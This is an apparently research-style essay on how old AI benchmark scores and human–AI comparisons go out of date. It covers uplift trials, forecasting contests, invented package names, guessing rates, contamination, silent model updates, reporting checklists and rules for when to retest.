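METR's later work has avoided asking anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and company founders. It asked them in three different ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median reported increase in speed was 3 times. METR expected the increase in speed to be larger than the increase in value, because people may use AI for quick extra tasks that aren't worth much.

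These figures depend on people's guesses about how they would do without AI, and the developers in the first trial were wrong about this by about 40 percentage points. The new respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown. That trial studied different people, though, and measured time rather than value. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the public output, it was confident that the gains were overstated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may not be typical.

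METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which every participant used AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

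Assigning everyone the same task prevents participants from holding back tasks that AI is good at, and nobody has to work without AI. But the baseline is now a person using Opus 4.6, so the result can't show how either group would compare with people working alone, and it can't directly update the 19% figure.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that researchers should test human–AI teams far more often, partly because a focus on beating people encourages developers to build AI that replaces them. They would keep solo tests of AI as a cheap first check. Testing teams is slower and more expensive, but solo scores can be a poor substitute for team results. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which improving an AI's solo accuracy could make the team less useful, because people found it harder to judge when to rely on the AI.

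### A human baseline renewed each season

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids much of this ageing by testing people and machines together on new questions. One question in spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. No one knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so they can't be in a model's training data. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots. In Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the bot team's average scores against the professionals were:

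| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A gap of zero would mean that the teams did equally well. The gap in summer 2026 has a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. Anyone who still quotes the 20-point gap from 2025 as current would be badly wrong. The change from spring to summer 2026 was too small to count as further progress.

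The bots did worse when Wilson ranked them and the professionals as individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The bots' result also depends on how their forecasts are combined. The team in the table is the top ten bots, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Someone could report the same season as a tie, a win for the best people or a clear win for the professionals over bots in general.

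The questions change each season, so differences between rows can reflect how hard the questions were as well as how much the bots improved. If one season has many easy questions, both teams will do well and the gap will shrink. Still, the people and bots in each row answered the same questions at the same time, which isn't true of most comparisons.

ForecastBench, another forecasting benchmark, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a result close to the Metaculus one. But the superforecasters' adjusted score has not changed since July 2024, so newer models are being compared with an older human result. If superforecasters now use AI to forecast, that score may understate how well they would do today.

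## When an old result still holds or overstates what AI can do

People who come across an old error rate often assume that AI makes fewer mistakes now. On ImageNet and the Remote Labor Index, they would be right. But the assumption depends on four premises:

1. Models have improved since the test.
2. The improvement extends to the task in the test.
3. The old score was sound, and in particular not too high.
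4. The reader wants to know about the best system available today.

If all four are true, the old score understates what AI can do. Otherwise, it may still be about right, or may even overstate what today's AI can do.

Models have improved over the past few years, but a single release may bring little overall gain. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same score, so an overall result for the older model was still a good guide to the newer one.

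Old faults can also return. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, a weakness he had thought was in the past. This is one reviewer's impression and was not measured.

A new model can make some of its predecessor's scores much more outdated than others. According to OpenAI figures collected by Iacono, GPT-5.6 scored 15.1 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, but only 5.8 points higher on Agents' Last Exam.

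### Invented package names in 2024 and 2026

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries. When language models write code, they sometimes name packages that don't exist. In 2024 Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this happened in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the package names against the registries (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026).

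| Models | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024 | 3.59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |
| Average commercial model of 2024 | 5.2% |
| Average open-weight model of 2024 | 21.7% |

Only some of the old study's figures would mislead a reader in 2026. The commercial average of 5.2% is still close to the rates of all five newer models, and the best result, 3.59%, is slightly better than any of them achieved. But the 21.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is more than four times the rate of DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new test.

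Even the small improvement on the 2024 commercial average of 5.2% may come only from a change in method. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct code as wrong, mostly because a package's name in the registry can differ from its name in code. Correcting this and some smaller faults lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. With the earlier method, the five models had rates of about 4.6% to 6.1%. Churilov took the method of finding package names from the 2024 study, so the 5.2% probably includes some of the same false alarms.

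The result doesn't show that the best systems of 2026 make this error as often as those of 2024. Churilov calls the five models "frontier", but Anthropic already offered the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4-mini is a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5.4. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, and neither Claude model used extended thinking. The test also left out agents that can look things up, which could avoid most of these errors by checking each name in the registry.

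A larger model would not necessarily do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The measured rates could also be too low, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have seen them in training.

Models rank differently depending on whether errors are counted per package mention or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mention but the lowest share of answers containing an invented name (2.15%). It refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

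### Guessing

Some errors depend on what a model does when it doesn't know something, and its general capability is a poor guide to that. Artificial Analysis measures this behavior with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models can decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

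In its November 2026 review, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its overall index and second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but the model guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In late October the firm had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which is slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the overall index. The settings differed, as Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort while GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum.

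A model can know more than its predecessor and still make more false statements. If $a$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly and $g$ is its guessing rate, then the share it answers wrongly is

$$(1-a)\,g$$

Suppose an old model answers 40% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 20% of the rest, so it gives wrong answers to 12% of all questions. If a new model answers 60% correctly but guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, it gives wrong answers to about 24% of all questions. Someone who relied on the old figure would expect half as many wrong answers as the new model gives.

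Newer models sometimes make fewer factual errors. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer than GPT-4o on typical web-search questions. The French technology magazine LeMagIT, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reported a significant drop in that model's hallucinations, although independent testers had found no major advance overall. So a model can guess less often even if its general scores hardly change, or keep guessing as often when those scores rise. The only way to update an old guessing rate is to measure it again.

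Something similar happens with medical decisions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 cancer treatment decisions in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. In some cases, the right response was to ask for missing information before choosing a treatment. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other seven models, and did not score higher overall.

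### Old scores that were too high

An old score may have overstated the model's ability. One common cause is contamination, which means that the model's training data included test questions or answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the weaknesses of benchmarks and found problems including contamination and the gaming of results.

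Researchers may have contributed to contamination. Balloccu and colleagues audited 255 studies that tested ChatGPT and found that the studies had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to OpenAI's models within a year, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. The items were no longer secret, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them.

Suppose a model has seen a share $c$ of the test items and gets all of those right, and can solve a share $a$ of the others. Its score is then

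$$c+(1-c)\,a$$

With $c = 0.3$ and $a = 0.5$, the model scores 65%. A better model that can solve 60% of the items but has seen none of them scores 60%, so it looks worse. The old 65% overstates what either model can do on new questions.

Models can also score lower on new test items even when there is no proof of contamination, as when they lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2.

Selective reporting has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 200 questions, and each version has a 60% chance of getting any question right. The best of the ten will typically score about 65%. If the developer publishes only that result, luck will have inflated the reported accuracy by about five points.

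Developers can also raise a score by spending heavily on computing. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to do well on an ARC-AGI test. Such a score may be accurate, but it overstates what someone with an ordinary budget would have got from the model.

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight in its index to tests with private questions, to make gaming harder, and removed GPQA Diamond because leading models had saturated it. GPT-6 Astra had scored 61 the day before the firm announced the changes. In November the firm described GPT-6 Astra as on par with GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57. The harder set of tests probably explains the difference, so a reader who compares the old 61 with current scores would overrate GPT-6 Astra by about four points.

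An accuracy figure can also hide how bad the errors are. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition. Contestants had to write one program to estimate a treatment's effect in each of 7,700 datasets. The organisers had never published the contestants' programs, which reduced the risk that the model had seen them. Three of the 20 programs the model wrote failed to run.

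Eight of the other 17 did about as well as the middling human entries, but none matched the best ones. Two programs had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, in a field where an effect of 0.8 counts as large. They raise the average error of all 17 to about 19 billion, so the average doesn't show how a typical program did. A pass rate would be no better, because it would count these failures the same as small ones.

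This test is also dated, because its human entries are ten years old and developers have released many models since Codex 5.2. An agent that could run its program on trial data and fix the errors might have avoided some of the failures.

### Changes under the same name

When developers change a model without changing its name, the old score belongs to a system that users can no longer reach.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law wrong (10%). The researchers asked it each of those seven questions ten more times, and it never answered correctly. In April, the model under the same name got one question in 68 wrong (1.5%). Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement, given the 70 failures in a row.

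GPT-5.4 also improved, from 96.6% to 100%, on a set of 58 questions about construction insurance. That is a difference of only two questions, so it is much weaker evidence of a change.

Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which makes a product that applies such rules without a language model, so they have an interest in showing that language models are unreliable. They also couldn't see inside the companies' systems, and a new default setting could have had the same effect as a new model. But a user who relied on the March figure would have been wrong either way.

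These changes were improvements, but others make a model worse at some tasks, as Anthropic's added safeguards did for Claude Fable 5 on software work. An unannounced change may also have affected Churilov's results. The label "deepseek-chat" was supposed to mean DeepSeek V3.2 during the test, but data the service returned in the same period named deepseek-v4-flash instead, so the 4.80% may come partly from another model.

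### Users without the frontier model

Many people use a cheaper model than the best one available. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. Sol costs a quarter as much for the same amount of text. It is on par with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, on Artificial Analysis's index, so people who used Sol in November had a model roughly as capable overall as that flagship. For them, a September result for GPT-6 Astra may be a better guide than a new one for GPT-6.2 Astra.

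Other users are much further behind. A company may still run an open-weight model from 2024 on its own computers. The model stays the same until the company replaces it, so a sound 2024 test of that model still applies. Churilov suggests that smaller and older open-weight models still in use may invent package names as often as the models of 2024 did, but did not test any of them.

### "You tested the wrong model"

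Researchers disagree about how much weight to give findings that AI fails at something. Some say critics keep citing obsolete systems. Others say that this objection can be used against any finding, and that progress on benchmarks doesn't carry over to open-ended work.

In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, the strongest model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older in 995 of 12,643 papers (about 8%) from 2025 and early 2026. Among those with a capability score, the median gap to the frontier was 29.35 ECI points, or more than two model generations. The count is uncertain because only 207 of the papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others just said "ChatGPT". The 207 papers, at least, are a poor basis for conclusions about the models of 2026.

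Critics of AI also quote old or undated results in passing. Perrett and colleagues mention a test on which frontier models answered 10% of questions correctly and human experts 90%, but in that sentence they don't name the models or give the date. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the gap still exists.

The best reply to the objection that a study tested an outdated model is that it applies to almost any careful study. Companies release new models every few weeks, and a careful study takes months, so a newer model will almost always be available by the time anyone reads the results. If that were enough to dismiss a study, no finding of failure could count. The objection would also apply to old successes, since a newer model may do worse. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, papers with negative conclusions had not tested models further from the frontier than papers with positive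 ones.

Testing many strong models weakens the objection. Zhang and colleagues found that for 42.1% of the cancer decisions, none of their nine models gave the correct answer, so the choice of one weak model can't explain the result. A poor answer key may explain some of it, though. For 419 of the 2,005 decisions, the key was the treatment that doctors had given in a published case. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could recommend the standard treatment and be marked wrong. For 66.4% of these decisions, no model was right, compared with 35.7% of those based on treatment guidelines.

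Zhang and colleagues also conclude that model quality is no longer the main obstacle to using AI models in medicine. This is a prediction about later models, and their test can't support it. The newest model they tested came out in April 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the objection that they tested the wrong models is fair here.

The argument about open-ended work doesn't depend on old models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a similar result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found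 none of the evaluations useful. The gap likely exists because developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses benchmark trends to estimate the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, then compares that estimate with data on work inside AI companies. The estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived it from models' ECI scores, so it isn't a direct measurement by METR.

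Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, gives the strongest answer to this argument in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026). He points out that AI can be worse at a task without improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and is improving quickly on nearly all of them. He accepts that progress may be slower in a few areas, such as creative writing and judging which research is worth doing.

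Naam's ratios and Todd's estimate are closer than they look. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a ratio of 33 is a delay of

$$4\times\log_2 33\approx 20\text{ months}$$

and a ratio of 41 is a delay of about 21 months. Both are close to Todd's "couple of years". The real disagreement is about whether the delay is growing. Naam says it is, because the tasks that models could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Four months of data from one company is not much to go on.

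The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index supports Todd, because people judge the work and much of it has no single correct answer. But the index gives reviewers a professional's finished work to compare with, and research on an open question has no equivalent. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with better models. This should provide better evidence than either side has now, since a single test can show that AI is behind but not whether it is catching up.

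Until then, neither side can settle a question about a particular task by pointing to general trends.

### Which claims age fastest

Iacono sorts claims into four types according to how easily a new model or product change can make them outdated:

| Type of claim | How sensitive it is to change |
|---|---|
| What current models can do, and how they rank | High after a major new release |
| How a product behaves, including its refusals, speed and cost | High when the product or its settings change |
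| What kinds of errors models make, and why | Variable, and the pattern may last even if the score changes |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often slower, but still dependent on the model |

This is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested how well it predicts which claims will fail.

The package-name study's error rates are claims about what current models can do, which should age quickly. The open-weight rate did, but the commercial rate hardly moved in two years. The study also found that models invented more package names in JavaScript than in Python. By 2026 this pattern had reversed, and all five of Churilov's models had rates 2.3 to 3.5 points higher in Python. The pattern changed more than the commercial error rate did, so here Iacono's order is better for deciding what to check first than for predicting what has changed.

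Claude Opus 4.6's 10% error rate on the spacecraft law fits Iacono's second type, because it depended on what Anthropic was serving under that name. The figure was out of date within about a month, without a new release.

METR's 2025 trial of software developers found that AI tools slowed them down by 19%, even though they believed the tools were saving them time. The slowdown depended on the tools of early 2025 and may well be out of date. The mistaken belief is a finding about how well people judge their own work, and better tools won't necessarily change it.

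## How to date a result and decide when to test again

Readers can judge whether an old result still holds only if the researchers recorded what they tested and when. Few papers contain enough detail. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full text of 3,052 papers for every setting that applied to the main model, such as its prompting strategy, reasoning mode and tools. Only 36 papers (1.2%) reported all of them. The share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from early 2026.

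### What a comparison has to state

A comparison of AI with people combines two measurements, and each needs its own date and details. The AI result needs the exact model version, configuration, test version, scoring rule and test dates. The human result needs the make-up of the group, its working conditions and the date it took the test. The two dates can be years apart, as on ForecastBench, where the human score has not changed since July 2024.

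The following sentence gives none of these details:

> AI gets 3.57% of images wrong, while people get 5.1% wrong.

A dated version might read:

In the 2015 ImageNet competition, a combination of ResNet neural networks had a top-5 error rate of 3.57% on the test photographs. In 2014, one trained annotator had a top-5 error rate of 5.1% on a sample of 1,500 test photographs.

The second version will stay true no matter what is released later. It also specifies that "people" meant one annotator and that "wrong" meant wrong after five guesses. It is almost four times as long, but a writer short of space can keep the most important parts: "In 2015, neural networks made fewer errors on ImageNet than one trained annotator had made a year earlier."

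A claim can include the year and still overgeneralise. "In 2015, AI beat people at recognising images" is dated, but the comparison was with one annotator on one benchmark.

For language models, Iacono suggests reporting the snapshot, the date of the run, the score and the configuration. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier, so its behaviour shouldn't change when the developer updates the product. Comparisons between models need dates too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a report that companies have made their own models look better by comparing them with competitors' outdated scores.

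### What three proposed standards require

Three proposals would make authors record at least some of this information. VERSIO-AI is a 13-item checklist by Gringras and Salahshoor for papers that test language models on practical tasks. STREAM covers developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. Iacono's model-currency statement is a paragraph that authors complete when they publish and can update later.

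| Information | VERSIO-AI | STREAM | Model-currency statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Core item | Required | Required |
| Test dates | Item outside the core | Not an item | Required |
| Configuration | Reasoning mode in the core, other settings outside it | Required, including active safeguards | Required |
| Version of the test | Not an item | Changes to the recommended method | Not an item |
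| Make-up of the human baseline | Type of comparison only | Required in detail | Not an item |
| Date of the human baseline | Not an item | Not an item | Not an item |
| Later models | Not an item | Forecast of near-term performance | List of newer models |

VERSIO-AI has three core items, and Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject any paper missing one of them before review. Authors would have to give the model's exact identifier, say whether its reasoning mode was on, and declare what level of capability they meant to measure. The declared level has to fit the model, so a paper on GPT-5.4-mini could claim to measure a commonly deployed model but not the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting all three items would take about two sentences.

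This core omits the test date, which is a serious gap. Without it, readers can tell only that the test took place between the earliest date the model's identifier allows and the date of publication. In their own audit, Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume a test date for about 94% of the papers they scored.

A separate specification for VERSIO-AI has a different minimum, the model version and the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two minimums. The specification's minimum is more useful for dating an old result, although it lets authors omit the reasoning mode. Requiring all four details would add only a few words. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for research projects that use language models, already combines the model's version and access date in one core item.

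*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most thorough of the three on human baselines. At a minimum, developers must report how many people took the test, their qualifications and scores, and the time and resources they had. For full credit, developers must also describe how they recruited and motivated people, how long a typical question took, and how uncertain the human score is. These details must appear in the developer's own report even if another organisation tested the people. A developer that tested nobody must explain why and offer some other comparison.

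None of these items covers when the people took the test, possibly because STREAM treats human performance as a "more static comparison point" than the latest AI results. That is probably true over a few months, but METR's second trial of software developers shows how quickly a baseline can change. Within a year of the first trial, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. STREAM's sample text describes experts who could use the internet but not AI tools, and a reader would need the date to know how unusual working without AI was.

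### Keeping a result up to date after publication

Iacono proposes that authors add a short note, which requires no new experiment, when a journal accepts their paper. The note lists the models and system changes that have appeared since they stopped collecting data, and explains which conclusions these might affect.

The full model-currency statement also says what kind of claim the paper makes, whether the authors reran any part of the test on a newer model, and whether the conclusion held. It ends with the date or event that will prompt the next review, or says that the authors plan no further update.

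Iacono completed the statement for the paper that proposed it. Data collection ended on July 17, 2026, and a note ten days later listed two new Gemini models from Google DeepMind. Iacono did not rerun anything, because a better AI model could not change findings about published papers. The next review is due by July 17, 2027, or sooner if Iacono adds more papers to the audit or new evidence changes the proposal.

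*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say how the model's performance might improve over the next 3 to 6 months as people find better ways to use it. For models that anyone will be able to download, they must also cover the next 12 to 24 months, since users can keep modifying these models after release. For full credit, developers must also predict when a model in the same family might reach an important risk threshold. These forecasts give readers a rough idea of how long the result will stay current, although they come from a company with an interest in the answer.

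### Which standards are in use

The creators of all three standards present them as proposals. VERSIO-AI is a candidate specification open for public comment, and Gringras and Salahshoor expect to revise at least two of its items. They list six papers that meet the specification within limits, but they picked these papers themselves, so the list doesn't show that any author has used the checklist. Iacono has used the model-currency statement on only one paper, and nobody has tested whether such statements help readers make better decisions.

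STREAM's creators developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared recent model reports with the standard. Outside reviewers have therefore used STREAM to assess developers, but this does not mean that developers have agreed to follow it.

Medical researchers already have guidelines, including TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 main items and 50 subitems for studies of language models. But Gringras and Salahshoor point out that neither TRIPOD-LLM nor similar guidelines cover the most common kind of capability study, in which researchers give an existing model a practical task and score its answers.

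### What can trigger a new test

Iacono suggests four possible times to test again: when a major successor in the same model family comes out, when the tested model is retired, when there is an important change in its tools or in how the service routes requests, and on a review date set in advance.

A new model's version number is a poor guide to whether to test again. Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's score on the Remote Labor Index, while GPT-6 Astra only matched GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index. A release from any company might overturn a claim about "language models", so checking only newer models from the same family can be too narrow.

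Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer compare it with its successor under the same conditions unless they have their own copy. The best time to test again is therefore when the developer announces the retirement.

A change to a model's tools or safeguards can matter as much as a new model, as the classifier added to Claude Fable 5 did for software work. Anthropic announced that change, but users may not be told about others. Claude Opus 4.6's answers about spacecraft law, for example, improved without notice under the same model name. Only scheduled retesting is likely to catch unannounced changes.

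Iacono's triggers for retesting all concern the AI system or the calendar. A comparison with people should also be retested when the test's answer key is corrected or when people's way of working changes, for example as AI tools spread.

Researchers should decide what will trigger a retest before they see how a new model performs. Otherwise they might retest only the failures they expect the new model to fix, and leave old successes unchecked. Iacono recommends keeping the original analysis intact and publishing each update with its own date, even when the conclusion doesn't change.

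### Calendar dates and capability thresholds

A calendar trigger is simple, and outsiders can easily check whether researchers have kept to it. Its weakness is the wait. If researchers review a claim every $T$ months, and an important model is equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait between its release and the next review is

$$\frac{T}{2}$$

With a review every six months, the average wait for the next one is three months and the longest is six. Epoch AI, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, estimates that the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, it would rise by about 6 points between reviews, or half the gain of a typical model generation.

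Shorter intervals between tests reduce the wait for a new result, but rushed tests can understate what a model can do. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late and that the extra time had improved the results. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic (2026) says it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

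A capability trigger means testing again when models have improved by a certain amount. This avoids unnecessary work when progress is slow and leads to new tests quickly when progress is fast. But someone has to measure the new model to tell whether it has crossed the threshold, and a general index may be the wrong measure. Overall capability rose a great deal between 2024 and 2026, yet commercial models invented package names at almost the same rate. A general trigger would have led to several new tests of that claim. It could also fail to prompt a test when a new model guesses much more often than its predecessor but has the same overall score.

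The choice of comparison model also matters. Suppose the threshold is 10 points and, after researchers test a model, its developer releases five more, each 3 points better than the one before. If the researchers compare each release with the previous one, they will never run a new test. If they compare it with the model they last tested, they will run a new test at the fourth release, which is 12 points ahead.

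Researchers can combine the two approaches by testing after any large improvement, or on a fixed date if none occurs. Anthropic's current policy for its own models is similar.

### Company and official rules

Developers and governments already have some rules about when to test models again. These rules address the dangers that models pose, so they don't stop anyone from quoting an old error rate, but they provide practical examples of intervals and triggers for retesting.

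The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026 commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models, and some internal ones, as of a stated date no more than 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the previous one may therefore describe the situation as it was about seven months earlier.

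Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than any model it has analysed, in which case it has 30 days to publish. Both rules compare the new model with those Anthropic has already analysed, so a series of small improvements can eventually trigger an analysis.

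Under the policy, Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is "significantly" more capable. The deadlines apply to its reports and analyses, not to rerunning any particular test. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only models with "systemic risk", the law's category for the most advanced models.

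The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points early on, and complete a full assessment of systemic risks before they put the model on the market. They then monitor the model in use, and assess the risks again before they update the Model Report, which documents the model's safety.

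### The cost of testing again

Iacono acknowledges that a full rerun after every model release would be expensive and often unnecessary. EuroExec, the test of business problems written by professionals, took more than 4,000 hours of work, for example.

A claim that names the model and the test date doesn't need a rerun. Writers need to rerun the test only if they want to say what AI can do now, and they can avoid this by reporting the old result in the past tense.

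For claims about the present, Iacono proposes that the effort should depend on how much is at stake, how far the authors want the claim to reach and how easily a new model could change it. The following table shows how this could work for the stakes and the sensitivity of a claim:

| Stakes | Sensitivity to new models | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A blog post on how badly programmers judge their own speed | Date the wording |
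| Low | High | A magazine's ranking of chatbots | Date the wording and list newer models |
| High | Low | Health advice based on how patients phrase questions | Check on a fixed date whether the explanation still applies |
| High | High | A hospital's belief that AI can't choose cancer treatments safely | Retest selected cases after a significant release |

A simple calculation makes the same point. Let $p$ be the chance that the conclusion has changed, $L$ the loss from acting on an outdated conclusion, and $C$ the cost of a new test. If the test would reveal any change in time for people to act on it, it is worth running when

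$$p\,L > C$$

Suppose a test costs $20,000 and there is a 30% chance that the conclusion has changed. A small publisher that would lose $10,000 if the old conclusion no longer held has an expected loss of $3,000, so the test isn't worth the money. A hospital group that would lose $1 million has an expected loss of $300,000, so the test is clearly worthwhile. Nobody knows the probability exactly, but the type of claim gives a rough idea, since rankings usually change sooner than findings about people.

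A new test can be much smaller than the original. EuroExec's experts took about 50 minutes to grade each answer. At that rate, they could grade a new model's answers to 40 of the 413 problems in about 33 hours. A test this small can detect only a large change, but it can show whether a full rerun is worthwhile. The EU's Code similarly saves effort by using lighter evaluations before the full assessment.

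Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders should pay for access to the newest models and require authors to report their settings in return, though they haven't estimated how much this would help. Without such funding, they warn, independent researchers may be left testing older models on free accounts, while a few wealthy labs with close ties to industry do most of the research on new ones.

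## How to estimate present performance from an old score

Someone who has an old benchmark score and needs a current one can choose from four methods, which the table lists from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What it involves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | Running the old and new models side by side on the whole test | The test is still sound and the new model hasn't seen the answers |
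| Bridge test | Running both models on a chosen part of the test | The same, and the chosen part represents the rest |
| Common scale | Predicting the score from the new model's overall capability | Scores on this test follow overall capability |
| Trend | Predicting the score from the time that has passed | Progress continued at the past rate and extended to this task |

Suppose that in 2024 a team gave a model 500 written medical cases, and it diagnosed 68% of them correctly. Physicians working without AI averaged 74% on the same cases. In December 2026, a writer wants to know whether AI is still worse than physicians at diagnosing such cases.

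### Running the whole test again

The best evidence would come from giving both the 2024 model and a current one all 500 cases, with the same prompt, tools and grading. The old model is worth retesting even though the team already knows its score, because the test conditions may have changed. If it now gets 72% instead of 68%, something other than the model has probably changed, such as the prompt or the grader. If the current model gets 90%, its lead is 18 points rather than the 22 suggested by the old score.

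METR had a related problem in January 2026, when it released a new version of the task set behind its time horizons. It couldn't directly compare growth rates on the two versions over the whole period because it had not re-estimated all the models (METR, 2026).

If the team published its cases in 2024, the current model may have seen them in training. The team can check by giving both models another 50 cases that nobody has published. If only the current model does worse on these, it has probably seen the old ones. If both do worse, the new cases are probably harder.

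### Running part of it

A bridge test costs much less than a full rerun. Iacono, who calls it a "sentinel bridge", recommends choosing the cases in advance and including those most likely to change the conclusion, such as cases that are borderline, difficult or dangerous to get wrong. The right number of cases depends on the task and the stakes. Nobody has yet tested whether small bridge tests predict the results of full reruns.

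Suppose the team can afford 60 cases and the current model gets 54 right, or 90%. For a small sample and a high score, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the simpler formula used for the ImageNet figures. With a score $p$ on $n$ cases and $z=1.96$, the 95% range is

$$
\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}
$$

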